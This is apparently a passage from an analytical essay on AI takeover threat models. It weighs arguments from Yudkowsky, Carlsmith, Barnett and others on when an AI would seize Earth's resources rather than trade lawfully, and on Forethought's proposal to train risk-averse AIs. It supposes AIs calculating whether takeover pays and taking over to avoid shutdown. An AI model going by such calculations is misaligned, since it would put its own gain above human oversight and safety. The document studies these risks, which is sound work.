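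They therefore need a separate argument that the Earth is worth stripping. Sunlight delivers roughly 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land, and the living matter on an average square metre contains roughly 100 million more. They find it implausible that acquisition costs would outweigh this, given how easily people already obtain a surplus from the planet. They also don't think it matters that far more energy is available elsewhere, because, as *But why would the AI kill us?* also argues, an AI can harvest both the sun and the biosphere.

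These figures show that there is something to gain, but they leave out most of the cost. They also show that the living matter on a square metre is worth only about ten days of its sunlight, so the lasting gain comes from holding the land, which people will defend. Joules per square metre do not measure the cost of a war or the danger of losing what the AI already has. The surplus people obtain is weak evidence about those costs, since crops and forests can't organise against farmers. The model also has no real opponents. It represents other agents only as part of how a region responds, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that they assume a more or less omniscient agent that can predict the response.

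The argument is far stronger for an AI that people could hardly hurt. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers one powerful enough to surround the sun with collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky expects it not to leave the gap, just as Bernard Arnault would not give someone $77.18, the same share of his $170 billion fortune, merely because he could afford it.

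The analogy is a good answer to the claim that an AI would spare the Earth simply because the Earth is small. But a gain that small may not be worth fighting over. If the AI expected people to destroy more than one part in 2.2 billion of its income, it would do better to leave the gap than to close it. Against this, *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. The AI would then gain security as well as sunlight, which could justify a much higher acquisition cost.

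### Seizing or earning

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that even if an AI would gain by seizing resources, it might gain more by earning them. He makes the argument in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An AI that wants paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of them. A war would waste resources and might fail, and other AIs would have as much reason as humans to resist. A takeover would therefore have to offer the AI more than it could gain lawfully, not just more than it already has.

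Suppose an AI has a probability p of winning a war, would end up with resources G if it won and nothing if it lost, and could lawfully obtain L without fighting. If it is risk-neutral in resources, it should attack only if pG is greater than L. An AI with an 80 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys 30 per cent of the world's resources can expect 56 per cent of the original total, so it does better by attacking if it would lawfully obtain 40 per cent. A more capable AI might have a 95 per cent chance of winning and destroy only 10 per cent, which raises its expected share to 85.5 per cent. But if its abilities would also let it lawfully obtain 90 per cent, it does better by trading. Barnett notes that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over compromise may also shrink.

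L depends heavily on the law. It is close to zero in the conflict that Salib and Goldstein describe, where AIs can't own property or enforce contracts. Barnett's argument therefore applies mainly if AIs have these rights or expect to get them soon.

Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that the same considerations applied to early humans and Neanderthals. Violence was costly, the Neanderthals had good reason to fight back, and no single human controlled the rest. Yet the Neanderthals died out, largely because of humans. Barnett agreed that a more intelligent population sometimes destroys another, but denied that it does so by default whenever the two have different values. One extinction is too little evidence to settle that, and early humans had no courts or markets through which to buy the Neanderthals' land.

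Thompson (2025) argues that even an acquisitive superintelligence would often not take everything. If people can move to a rival AI, competition limits what each AI can take from them. An AI without rivals benefits from keeping people productive, like an autocrat who lives off taxes. Suppose people produce 100 units if the AI takes nothing, and one unit less for each percentage point of their output that it takes. The AI gets the most by taking half, which gives it 25 units, whereas taking 90 per cent would give it only 9.

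This protects people only while their work is the best use of the resources they occupy. If the AI could produce 40 on the same land with its own machines, it would do better without the people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same objection to the hope that trade will keep an AI peaceful. They expect an AI to trade with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

If Barnett is right, an AI would also be more limited in how it acquires resources than in how much it acquires. He accepts that AIs might lawfully accumulate almost all the world's wealth, and doesn't think this would be very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, worried that AIs with that much wealth might decide that humans use too many resources, then lawfully reduce their rights and finally their numbers. An AI may even be able to grow larger by buying resources lawfully than by seizing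 them, because willing sellers resist less than victims.

### When takeover is nearly free

Carlsmith asks when it would be rational for an AI to attempt a takeover. The AI must compare its favourite takeover plan with its best alternative that doesn't involve a takeover. The comparison depends on its chance of success, how much it values success, how much it dislikes failure, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.

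He argues that the classic case for AI risk, which he associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes an assumption that renders most of this comparison unnecessary. It assumes that some AIs could take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and in many different ways, which amounts to assuming that the acquisition cost is close to zero. Such an AI can ignore the risk of failure, and if it dislikes one method it can use another, so it needs only a slight preference for having more power.

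Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip shows how much the assumption matters. The AI makes the paperclip, then takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies that the plan would be less appealing if it carried even a 1 per cent risk that someone would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. If the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it made the paperclip, a takeover can raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the risk is ten times as large as that gain.

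Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with people in a reply to his critics. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The money is worth the same to them, and only the effort needed to get it differs. He says he doesn't know of a very clean argument that AIs that could not take over easily would seek power in harmful ways. He sees mostly a list of difficulties, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

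Barnett answers that even an easy takeover may be irrational, since an AI might calculate that it would end up with one paperclip fewer than it would by lawful means. But if success is almost certain and lawful gains are almost as large as the whole world, the decision depends on differences too small for anyone to estimate, so people have little reason to rely on the outcome.

It is uncertain whether any AI will be in such a position. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over by itself if capabilities rise extremely fast. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist. Some would be improving security and watching the new system, and others would belong to its developer's competitors. He is less hopeful about avoiding a situation in which several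 AIs could together disempower humanity, since much of the protection against any one AI would come from other AIs.

### When more is worth very little

A limit can also come from what the AI wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the last. The value that it recommends they place on wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

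where a larger α makes the AI more cautious. However rich the AI becomes, this value never exceeds 1. In Forethought's main example α is 0.01, so $100 provides 63 per cent of all the value that wealth could ever give the AI, and $394 provides 98 per cent.

Suppose this AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and would have nothing if it failed. Humans offer to pay it to cooperate instead, but it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will keep their word. Rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to it, however much the universe contains. Cooperation is worth 0.51·u(x), where x is the payment, and this exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same doubts would demand 98 per cent of the universe.

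The method also works if the AI is less cautious. With an α ten thousand times smaller, the AI would be nearly risk-neutral when gambling with $1,000, but would still prefer a 51 per cent chance of about $3.94 million to a 50 per cent chance of the universe.

The free-bundle test shows that this limit doesn't depend on the price of inputs. An AI with $1,000 and an α of 0.01 would gain less than one twenty-thousandth of the value it already had if it were given another $1,000. It would still accept the gift, and any other gain that was free and certain, but it would refuse to take risks. For example, it would turn down a chance at the universe if the attempt carried more than about a 1 in 22,000 risk of losing its $1,000.

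Dangers too small to stop a risk-neutral AI can therefore stop one with this value curve. In the earlier example of unlawful acquisition, where a risk-neutral thief did best by taking 100 units, a thief with an α of 0.01 per unit should take only 69. Forethought adds that such AIs would be extremely reluctant to buy risky assets, which makes it very hard for them to take control by gradually growing rich.

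Too much caution would also be a problem, because an AI with a very high α would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Given the same choice, the AI in the main example would cooperate.

Forethought acknowledges that its proposal would not restrain an AI that was almost certain of winning, because such an AI would have to be even more certain of being paid to prefer a deal. The value curve therefore gives the least protection when the acquisition cost is close to zero, as in the classic argument. Forethought hopes that people could first make deals with less powerful AIs and use those AIs' work to make later AIs safe.

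Developers also may not be able to train risk aversion reliably. They can let AIs gamble with small sums, but they can't safely offer one a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

Even if the training works, it limits what each AI wants but not how many AIs there are. If copies of one system care equally about each other's wealth, a single payment of $394 would satisfy them all. If each copy cares only about its own wealth, a billion copies would need $394 billion, and every new copy would add to the demand for resources.
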